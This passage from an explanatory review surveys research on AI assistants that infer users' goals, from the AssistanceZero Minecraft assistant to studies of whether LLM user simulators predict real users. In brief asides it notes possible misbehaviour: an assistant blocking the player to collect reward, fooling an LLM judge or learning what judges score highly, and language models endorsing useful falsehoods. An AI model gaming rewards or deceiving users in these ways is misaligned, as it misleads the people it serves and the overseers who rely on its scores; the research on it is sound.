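where $s'$ is the building after both have acted. A correct action is worth +1 and an incorrect one −1, whoever takes it. If the assistant thinks that an empty spot should hold stone with probability $p$ and should otherwise stay empty, placing stone there is worth $p - (1 - p) = 2p - 1$ on average. For the immediate reward, that beats doing nothing only if $p$ is above 1/2.

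### Why ordinary reinforcement learning did almost nothing

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts a policy directly based on the rewards it collects. PPO easily learned to build a house it could see, but it hardly helped when assisting someone else.

An untrained assistant doesn't know where blocks belong. If one guess in ten is right, it loses 0.8 points per guess on average, while standing still loses nothing. Early in training, the assistant therefore learns most easily to leave the blocks alone, and if it never builds, it doesn't find out how to build well. The reward is also very noisy, because it includes points from the player's actions, which the assistant controls only indirectly.

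The researchers tried to encourage the assistant by rewarding it only for the blocks it placed itself. They warn that this could be dangerous, since the assistant might gain by stopping the player from placing blocks and placing them itself. They also added a training signal for choosing the right type of block. The table shows averages over 1,000 games with a simulated player and houses that were not in the training set.

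| Assistant | House completed | Player's actions | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

"Actions" here means blocks placed or broken. The best version of PPO had no memory of earlier steps, although memory should help an assistant infer a goal from what the player has done. Adding house prediction to PPO's training did not improve on that version.

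### Predicting first, then planning

AssistanceZero, the method in the last row, extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level. AlphaZero chooses moves by searching a tree of possible continuations, which requires knowing what state and reward each move leads to. In the building game the assistant knows neither, because the next state depends on what the player does and the reward depends on a house the assistant can't see.

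AssistanceZero fills both gaps with predictions. A neural network reads the history of the game so far and produces four outputs:

- how promising each of the assistant's actions looks,
- how much reward is still to come,
- how likely each type of block is at each location in the finished house,
- what the player will probably do next.

The assistant then simulates possible futures. At each point in the tree, it picks the action $a$ with the highest value of

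$$Q(h, a) + c\,\pi(a \mid h)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(h, b)}}{1 + N(h, a)}$$

where $h$ is the history, $Q$ the average result of this action in the simulations so far, $\pi$ the network's first impression of it, $N$ the number of times the search has tried it, and $c$ a constant. This is a bandit problem inside the larger game, and the second term encourages exploration. Say that $c$ is 1 and the search has tried one action 15 times, with an average result of 0.6 and a first impression of 0.7, and another once, with 0.5 and 0.3. The scores are 0.6 + 0.7 × 4/16 = 0.78 and 0.5 + 0.3 × 4/2 = 1.1, so the search looks at the second action again.

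After choosing an action for the assistant, the search samples a likely response from the player's predicted actions and estimates the reward from the predicted house. It adds this simulated response to the history, which updates the predicted house. The search can therefore account for what the assistant would learn by watching the player a little longer.

No computer could store a separate probability for each of $10^{400}$ houses. The network needs only ten probabilities for each of 1,100 locations, or 11,000 in total. These are enough to estimate the reward for an action because placing or breaking a block affects one location. Much of the increase in scale depends on splitting the goal into parts that a program can score one at a time, and a goal such as "write a fair reference for my former colleague" doesn't split up that way.

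During training, the network learns to match the search results and to predict the rewards, the player's actions and the true house. The researchers know the true house because they gave it to the simulated player. A further penalty keeps the network's predictions from shifting too far towards the houses it saw most recently. In a smaller test, the assistant built 25% of the house, compared with 18% without that penalty and none without memory. The margins of error were about five percentage points each, so only the importance of memory is clear.

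After training, the assistant did just as well when it acted directly on the network's output, without search. Its advantage over PPO therefore did not come from extra computation during the game.

The solution is approximate, despite the word "solving" in the paper's title, and isn't guaranteed to find the best strategy. The assistant's strategy is also a response to one fixed model of the player, whereas in a full solution the player would adapt to the assistant too. In July 2026, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac still described the general problem as largely considered intractable.

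### Choosing the simulated player

The settings for AssistanceZero imply about 8 million training steps, as many as in 5,500 full-length games. Laidlaw and colleagues had data from only 18 games with real people, played by five players. In half of them the player built alone, and in the other half an experienced Minecraft player helped without seeing the goal. With so few human games, all of the assistant's training depended on a program that simulated the human.

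They compared eight such programs. The table shows the main types and the share of the house each completes alone after a given time. Prediction error is the cross entropy on the actions of real people building alone, and lower is better.

| Simulated player | Prediction error | 3 minutes | 10 minutes | 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roughly Boltzmann-rational | 12.23 | 79% | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 82% | 100% | 100% |
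| Imitation | 1.89 | 9% | 41% | 71% |
| Imitation with planning | 1.98 | 26% | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 25% | 80% | 95% |

The first two programs, which learned by maximising the reward, built far faster than people do but predicted people's actions very badly. The imitator predicted individual actions best but built too slowly, probably because its small errors accumulated and led it into situations it had never seen a person handle. piKL, which combines imitation with tree search, predicted actions nearly as well as the imitator and built at a human pace.

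The researchers then trained an assistant with each simulated player and tested it with all eight. Assistants trained with the two reward-maximisers did worst, and those trained with the planning imitators did best. The result is similar to one from the much smaller assistive bandit, where assistants that assumed a person already knew the rewards usually did harm. In Minecraft, the faulty assumption is the field's standard one, that people are Boltzmann-rational. The researchers could check it against recorded behaviour because they had told the human players what to build.

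### Sixteen real players

To compare their method with how developers train language models, Laidlaw and colleagues trained two more assistants. The first learned to predict a builder's next action, as code-completion tools do, from 10,000 simulated games with the goal removed. The second started from that model and learned to imitate the human helper, which corresponds to the supervised fine-tuning that precedes RLHF. When the planning imitator was the player, it took 245 actions alone, 240 with the first assistant and 241 with the second. With the AssistanceZero assistant, it took 179, and the assistant built 26% of the house.

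Sixteen people then took part in a study. Each received a different house, new to all the assistants, and built it five times: once for practice, then once alone, once with the fine-tuned assistant, once with the AssistanceZero assistant and once with an expert human helper. The order of the last four rounds varied, because people get faster at building the same house. Participants didn't know which assistant they had, and they rated each one's helpfulness from 1 to 5.

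| Assistant | Average rating | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 1.7 | 1.4–2.0 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 | 2.7–3.5 |
| Human expert | 4.0 | 3.5–4.5 |

With the AssistanceZero assistant, people also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks than they did alone (one-sided test, p < 0.05). So an assistant that had practised only with a program did help people, though only moderately. The researchers describe a sizeable gap between it and the expert.

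The comparison with the fine-tuned assistant is less convincing as evidence about training methods. That assistant learned from nine games played by one helper, though the researchers tried 540 combinations of settings to make the best use of them. Developers of language models have far more examples. The study also did not include RLHF, which the researchers considered hard to apply here. More than half of an assistant's actions are usually movements, and a rater would struggle to judge whether a step to the left is more helpful than a step up.

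### What the assistant learned to read

Laidlaw and colleagues published recordings of three kinds of helpful behaviour that nobody had programmed. When a player marked the outline of a foundation, the assistant dug out the inside. When a player began a roof, the assistant worked out the shape and kept building while the player worked on another part of the house. When the assistant built the walls one block too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others. Participants singled out this ability to learn from corrections.

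Bayesian inference can model the last case. Suppose the assistant assigns a 60% probability to the player wanting walls four blocks high and 40% to her wanting three. Placing a fourth block is then worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so it starts a fourth row. The player then breaks a block in that row. If she would do so 20% of the time when she wants three rows, and 1% of the time by accident when she wants four, the probability that she wants three rises to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.006) = 93%. Removing each of the other blocks in the row is now worth 0.93 − 0.07 = 0.86. One correction therefore guides the assistant's decision about every block in the row, much as a description of spots helps the tourist with every spotted mushroom.

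The paper also credits the assistant with understanding pragmatic communication, but the evidence for this is thinner. The simulated player had little reason to signal, because it planned as though the assistant would never do anything. It may have picked up some signalling by imitating people who had a helper, but to infer a foundation from its outline, the assistant only needs people to build in predictable ways.

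Several simplifications remained. There was only one player, and she couldn't explain what she wanted. The assistant had to learn from her breaking a block what she could have told it immediately by saying "three blocks high." Her goal was a blueprint on the screen, so she couldn't change her mind, and the assistant couldn't change it for her by building flat roofs until she preferred them. A program computed the reward by comparing the building with the blueprint, so there was no rater to mislead.

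Mistakes had mild consequences too. A wrong block affects the score immediately, and anyone nearby can break it, whereas a deleted email may be gone for good. The researchers used a discount factor of 0.95, so a reward 50 steps away counts for less than 8% of an immediate one, although a game can last 1,500 steps. The game is therefore a much harder test of inferring a complicated goal than of planning for distant consequences.

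### From blocks to code and conversation

*Introducing BlockAssist*, from the software company Gensyn, announced a Minecraft demonstration that followed the AssistanceZero setup. Programming is an obvious next step because tests can check the result. Gensyn's *Introducing CodeAssist* described an early attempt to apply assistance games to short programming exercises. A fixed language model writes the suggestions, and a small second model learns when to help based on which lines the user keeps, corrects or deletes. The announcement included no measurements of how well this worked, and Gensyn now lists both products as no longer actively maintained.

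Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, took a different route and gave up inferring the goal. Their coding assistant tries to increase the user's *empowerment*, roughly how much her next actions affect what happens later. In practice, it learns to write whatever is predictable and to stop where she has a real decision to make. Training uses the longest piece $\ell_{n+1:n+i}$ of an existing program that a language model $\hat\pi$ finds likely enough, given the text $\ell_{1:n}$ before it:

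$$i^* = \max\{\, i : -\log \hat{\pi}(\ell_{n+1:n+i} \mid \ell_{1:n}) < \eta \,\}$$

Suppose the threshold $\eta$ corresponds to a probability of 80%, and the next four tokens have probabilities of 99%, 95%, 90% and 50%. The first three together have a probability of 85%, and all four have 42%, so the assistant learns to stop after the third.

In a study with 18 programmers, 78% preferred this assistant to an untrained model whose suggestions were limited to 20 tokens. They accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the untrained model's, and later deleted less of what they had accepted. Both acceptance rates are low, and all the tasks were competition problems. The method avoids the risk of guessing wrong about what the user wants, but the assistant cannot infer an unusual goal and help with it, which the Minecraft assistant did with roofs.

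In conversation, listing the possible goals is itself a problem. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the fixed goal with a changing set of goals in ordinary language. Someone may begin with "buy cake ingredients", narrow this to a vanilla cake for twelve, and then add "no dairy". A language model proposes possible sets of goals, removes those that no longer fit the conversation, and ranks the rest by comparing them in pairs.

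One of their tests separates proposing possible goals from ranking them. On 30 multiple-choice questions, the pairwise method always ranked the right answer first when it was among the candidates, while asking a model for the most likely one succeeded about 60% of the time. When a model had to produce the candidates itself, the pairwise method was right only 33% of the time, no better than the alternatives. The hard part was thinking of the right goal. The Minecraft assistant never had to do this, since every possible house was an arrangement of known blocks.

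In simulated shopping, household and coding tasks, at least one version of the method matched or beat assistants that kept no list of goals. Language models did most of the scoring, and picking the best of several versions makes a method look better than it is. Ma and colleagues use prompts instead of AssistanceZero's learned predictions and tree search, and they don't claim that the resulting decisions are optimal. Like the method that weighs the value of a clarifying question, theirs uses the structure of an assistance game without solving the whole game.

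Laidlaw and colleagues had proposed a method closer to their own. Messages would be the actions, a written description of a task would be the hidden goal, and one language model would play the user while another judged whether the assistant had completed the task. The assistant would earn no reward for fooling the simulated user, because the judge would have the real task description. The assistant could still fool the judge, unless the judge had an objective check, such as hidden tests for a program. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes similar training, with a simulated user whose intent is hidden from the assistant.

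## Do results from simulated users hold for real people?

The training that Laidlaw and colleagues proposed for chatbots needs a program to play the user. Much of the evidence about conversations also comes from such programs, called *user simulators*. They revealed instructions piece by piece in the tests by Laban and colleagues, answered REVOIR's clarifying questions, and played the customers in the television-shop chatbots' training.

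These studies dropped the bandit model's assumption of a single message, but an unrealistic simulator can introduce new simplifications, which are harder to notice than the old ones because nobody wrote them down as assumptions. When a conversation is modeled as a decision process, the user supplies the transition probabilities, since she determines what follows each reply.

In the example of the request for a table on Friday, when the booking was final, acting immediately was worth 7 points and asking first was worth 9 if the user answered. An assistant trained only with simulated users who always answer will learn to ask. But if 30% of real users gave up on the booking when they saw a question, asking would be worth only 0.7 × 9 = 6.3 points, and the assistant should book immediately.

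### What to hold constant

To test whether training with a simulator makes an assistant better for real people, a researcher needs to train several copies of the same assistant, each with a different simulator, while keeping the tasks, reward and amount of training the same. People then compare the copies without knowing which is which. The comparison must also include the untrained assistant so that the researcher can tell whether any of the simulators helped.

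A researcher might instead want to know whether a test with simulated users predicts how well an assistant will do with real people. In that case, they would keep the assistant, tasks and scoring the same and change only the user.

*Not Every User Says It All* (2026) points out that replacing a simulator changes several properties of the conversation at once. The researchers trained two versions of a small customer-service agent, one with a 20-billion-parameter language model as its user and the other with a 120-billion-parameter model. After four passes through the training tasks, each version outscored the other when tested with the model it had trained with, by 3.9 and 8.8 points. After eight passes, this pattern had disappeared. The researchers trained each version only once and tested on 34 tasks, so they don't treat either result as stable.

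### Same assistant, different practice partners

*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, by Suh, Raj and colleagues, comes close to the ideal test of training. The researchers built four simulators from one 14-billion-parameter language model. The first received a goal and an instruction to act as a user. The second did the same but continued from a real user's opening message, and the third also received a personality, such as being impatient. They fine-tuned the fourth on what people had typed in WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with chatbots.

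They then trained copies of a small assistant model (3 billion parameters) in conversations of up to five turns. Two other language models, given the simulated user's goal, scored each conversation.

In the user study, 283 people each chose a writing task, such as a blog post about learning a language. They saw replies from two unnamed assistants side by side and picked the better one, and the conversation continued from there for at least five turns.

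| Comparison | Win rate of the first assistant | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with plain role-play vs untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Trained with the fitted simulator vs untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Fitted simulator vs plain role-play | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

Practice with the plain role-playing model made no difference that people could detect, while the simulator fitted to real messages produced a clear but modest improvement. Participants often described the resulting assistant as more personal and more aware of context, though some found it long-winded when they wanted something brief.

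People did not try the assistants trained with the other two simulators, but two automated tests covered every assistant. In the first, WildBench, the assistant writes the next reply in each of 1,024 real conversations, and language models check it against a list of requirements. In the other, each assistant talked to simulators it had not trained with, including a second fitted simulator based on conversations from a different period. The last three columns give scores out of 100.

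| Trained with | WildBench win rate over untrained | Tested with plain role-play | Tested with the fitted simulator | Tested with the second fitted simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 68.5 | 60.9 | 61.1 |
| Plain role-play | 55.4% | 88.5 | 72.9 | 73.0 |
| Role-play, real first message | 59.9% | 87.6 | 78.2 | 74.7 |
| Role-play with personalities | 61.3% | 87.6 | 80.3 | 76.8 |
| Fitted simulator | 68.4% | 88.7 | 82.5 | 82.8 |

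With the plain role-playing user, all the trained assistants look about equally good. Differences appear only with the fitted simulators, and in a further test these differences grew as the conversation got longer. A developer who tested an assistant only with the simulated user it was trained with would have seen a 20-point gain that real people did not notice.

Even the fitted simulator overestimated the benefit of training. With it, the assistant trained on plain role-play scored 12 points higher than the untrained one, but people rated the two equally. The scores in the last three columns are the same kind of reward the assistants had trained on, so some of the gain may come from learning what the judges score highly.

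A larger language model did not make role-play more useful. With personalities added, assistants trained with the original 14-billion-parameter model beat the untrained assistant on WildBench 61.3% of the time, compared with 60.0% for a newer 14-billion model and 63.3% for a newer 32-billion model. When the simulators were fine-tuned on real messages, the win rate rose with size, from 67.9% at 7 billion parameters to 68.4% at 14 billion and 75.0% at 32 billion. Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger model writes more fluently without becoming more like a real user, whereas fine-tuning a larger model on real messages captures more of how people behave.

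The benefit of the fitted simulator also depended on the type of task. On WildBench, the assistant trained with it met 12.9 percentage points more of the requirements in creative writing than the one trained with plain role-play, 11.8 more in role-playing and 10.2 more in editing. The difference was not statistically significant in mathematics and coding. The user study covered only writing, where the choice of simulator seems to matter most, so its 58% may not hold for other tasks.

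### Customers who are too helpful

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares 451 people with 31 user simulators, all dealing with the same GPT-5.2 agent. Both groups played the customers in 165 airline and shopping tasks from τ-bench, a customer-service test that normally uses a simulated customer.

For each measured habit, a simulator's likeness to people is

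$$\text{likeness} = 100 \times \frac{2\min(m, h)}{m + h}$$

where $m$ is the simulator's figure and $h$ the figure for people. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people in 15.3% of theirs, which gives a likeness of 48. The overall index averages six scores. Four cover behaviour, one covers how closely the agent's success rate matches its success rate with people, and one covers how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's ratings. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. When the researchers compared groups of people with one another, the score was 92.7.

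The four behavioural scores cover style, how much information customers give, how they express doubt, and how they react when things go wrong. The table gives an example or two of each.

| Habit | People | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Short messages | 29.0% | 1.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Details such as order numbers, per message | 2.6 | 4.8 (UserLM-8b) |
| Messages expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% (GPT-4o), 3.0% (UserLM-8b) |
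| Messages that try a new approach | 8.4% | 19.1% (GPT-4o) |

Most of these differences make the agent's work easier. A simulated customer may open with her name, email address, order number and date of purchase, while a real one says she needs help with a return and leaves the agent to ask for the rest. When the agent fails, a real customer may say "This is ridiculous", but a simulated one does part of the agent's job by politely suggesting another way to find the order. The exception is uncertainty, which some simulators express too much and others too little.

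The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable. According to the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), earlier work by Naous and colleagues also found that assistants appear substantially worse with more realistic simulated users.

Simulated customers also tend to rate the agent more generously than people do. GPT-5.1 rated it as much more human-like and reported more willingness to use it again, although it was slightly stricter about whether the agent had completed the task. τ-bench's automatic score, which checks whether the database ends up in the expected state, often disagreed with people too. People considered 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. However, a customer can be satisfied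 even when the agent has broken company policy.

Telling a simulator to behave more like a person may not be enough. Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini instructions based on their findings and tested the model on 50 tasks. Some of its habits became more realistic, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

The results from human participants have limits too. Participants were also playing a part, with a goal set by the researchers and none of their own money at stake. A customer who has actually lost a fare might be less patient. Most participants were also English speakers in the United States.

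### Average users and varied users

The likeness formula compares averages. If half of real users give every detail at once and the rest give almost none, a simulator that always gives half the details has the right average but behaves like none of them. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) compares the whole range of behaviour instead.

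The researchers had a language model describe how the user behaved in each conversation, including how they made requests and responded to answers. A program then sorted the descriptions into 500 groups, and the researchers compared the share of real and simulated conversations in each. This reveals common behaviours that a simulator leaves out and behaviours it produces that real users don't show. To check the groups, the researchers showed 15 people sets of three descriptions, two from the same group. People picked out the odd one 86.7% of the time.

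The study covered 24 simulators in coding and writing. The table shows the distance from real users for some of them. Lower numbers mean a closer match.

| Simulator | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| HumanLM (fitted) | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| UserLM-8b (fitted) | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 0.42 | 0.61 |
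| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 0.47 | 0.62 |

Every simulator differed from real users much more than a second group of real users did, and this gap was larger for writing. As in the training experiment, making the simulator larger was not enough to close the gap. Combining two simulators that behaved differently matched real users better than using either one alone.

The two fitted simulators have only 8 billion parameters, yet they did about as well as the best commercial models. UserLM-8b had an advantage because its training data overlapped with the test conversations. In the customer-service study, the same two scored only 62.0 and 46.9 out of 100. Zhou and colleagues tested four specialised simulators, and the agent succeeded less often with each of them than with people. They attribute this to the simulators' difficulty following complicated role instructions.

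Fitting a simulator to human data helps most when the data resemble the intended use. Suh and colleagues fitted their simulator to ordinary chatbot conversations and used it to train an ordinary chatbot. A simulator fitted to conversations with people who want help with an essay may be poor at imitating people who want a refund.

### Practice that carried over to people

A simulator doesn't always have to be fitted to human data. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) trained an assistant to ask questions before it generates a picture. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, removed up to 15 details from each, and turned the rest into a short request. A language model with the full description played the user and answered only what the assistant asked. The assistant's reward was the share of missing details it recovered.

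With simulated users and a fixed number of questions, training raised that share from 28% to 78%. The researchers then recruited 76 people for 456 rounds. Each participant saw a photograph, described it in their own words, and answered questions for as long as they liked.

| Average per round | Untrained assistant | Trained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.9 | 2.8 |
| Words in the conversation | 195 | 267 |
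| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Gain in the picture's similarity to the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

People answered fewer questions, finished sooner and got pictures closer to the photograph, although they read and wrote more words. The gains can't be compared directly with those in simulation, because nobody knew exactly which details a person had left out.

This simulator may have worked where plain role-play failed because its task was narrower. It only had to answer questions correctly from a written description, so its conversational style hardly mattered. The reward also depended on details that a judge could check one by one. No one has tested this explanation. Participants could also look at the photograph throughout, which is easier than deciding what they want. The study compared the assistant only with its untrained version, so we can't tell whether a more realistic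 simulator would have done better.

Simulated impatience was less successful. The researchers trained another version with simulated users who could stop answering at any time, but it did no better with impatient test users than the version trained with patient ones. Real people stopped sooner with the better assistant. M R and colleagues suggest that they stopped once they felt they had communicated enough, whereas the simulated users stopped at random.

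The Minecraft assistant also helped people after practising only with a program, though that program partly imitated recorded players. In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) used simulated people to train an assistant that decides when to offer help unasked. In a study, 34 participants more often preferred its personalised responses, and their satisfaction and trust rose as it adapted to them over several sessions.

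### Can simulated tests still rank assistants?

A test that raises every assistant's score by 10 points still ranks them correctly, but the ranking can change if an easy user helps some assistants more than others. For example, an assistant that is excellent when it has every detail but poor at asking for missing ones could outrank a more consistent assistant when simulated users supply everything, then fall below it when real people leave details out.

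| Success rate | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| User gives every detail | 80% | 70% |
| User leaves some out | 40% | 60% |
| Simulated users, 90% of whom give every detail | 76% | 69% |
| Real users, 50% of whom give every detail | 60% | 65% |

The simulated test picks A, but B is better for real users.

Rankings from simulated users sometimes hold for real people. For *Interactive Visual Gym* (2026), 45 people cooked in a simulated kitchen with three unnamed assistants and ranked them. The measure of quality from simulated users agreed with the participants' preferences, even though the simulated users spoke much more often than people did. This is a weak test, because a random ranking of three assistants would be completely right one time in six. The simulators in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) learned from records of real conversations to judge replies as well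 as write messages, and their ratings correlated more strongly with people's ratings than those of prompted simulators did.

Medical advice is a case where simulation failed. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the United Kingdom written scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what to do about it. Some consulted one of three language models from 2024, and the rest used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. When the models received the whole scenario, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who used the models named one in less than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the people who didn't use them.

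Information was lost in both directions between users and models. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues examined closely, the user's first message left out important facts. Across all the conversations, the models mentioned a relevant condition 66% to 73% of the time, but people often didn't include it in their final answer. When they replaced the people with simulated patients, the models scored better, but the results correlated only weakly with those of real users, so they were a poor guide to which scenarios people would find difficult.

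Zhou and colleagues propose that researchers use simulators to compare many assistants, then have people complete a smaller set of easy and difficult tasks from every area to check that the ranking stays the same. The conversations used to improve a simulator should be separate from those used to test it. This costs much less than a full human study, but it still depends on people trying the tasks on which simulators are most misleading.

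### Has anyone repeated the small experiments?

No one appears to have directly tested the findings from the mushroom experiment or the assistive bandit with real users and a language-model assistant. The closest studies change only part of the original set-up.

Liu and colleagues, who had language models play the mushroom guide, also had them recommend houses or restaurant meals to fictional customers, with the same arrangement of features and values. The GPT models they tested generally put more weight on honesty in these more familiar settings than in the mushroom forest. When told to care only about being helpful, GPT-4 Turbo endorsed some useful falsehoods about houses, but fewer than people had about mushrooms. The arithmetic was identical, so the story around a bandit problem can affect the result. But language models gave the advice, and no real person received it.

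*Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?* also puts a language model in the teacher's place. The task, a small decision process, comes from research on human teachers. A learner, again hypothetical, has taken a poor route through a network of rewards, and the teacher reveals one connection that would help her find a better route.

Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, had a language model play the assistant in a simplified version of the flight-booking task of Lin and colleagues. As in the similar experiment by Tsvilodub and colleagues, small models did much better after they learned to imitate an ideal Bayesian assistant. The skill also carried over to hotels and to shopping for real products. In the main experiment, though, all 624 users were simulated, and the human participants played the assistant.

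These results suggest that a language model can learn the kind of inference a small model describes, but they don't show whether people give a language model the kind of evidence the small model assumes. The mushroom guides, for instance, had a table of values and a menu of messages, while a person typing to a chatbot has neither.

A direct test could use one language model throughout and ask people to advise it about something they care about, such as what to read. Some would advise it about a single choice and others about many. Since participants would have no assigned values to score against, researchers could adapt the method of *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (2024) and score the model on how well it predicts each person's later choices. In each version of that study, about 40 people answered questions about their taste in news for five minutes, then chose between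 articles in 15 pairs. If the findings of Sumers and colleagues carry over, people advising on many choices should describe what they like more often than they name particular articles. When they do name one, a model that infers why they chose it should predict their later choices better than a model that takes the instruction literally.
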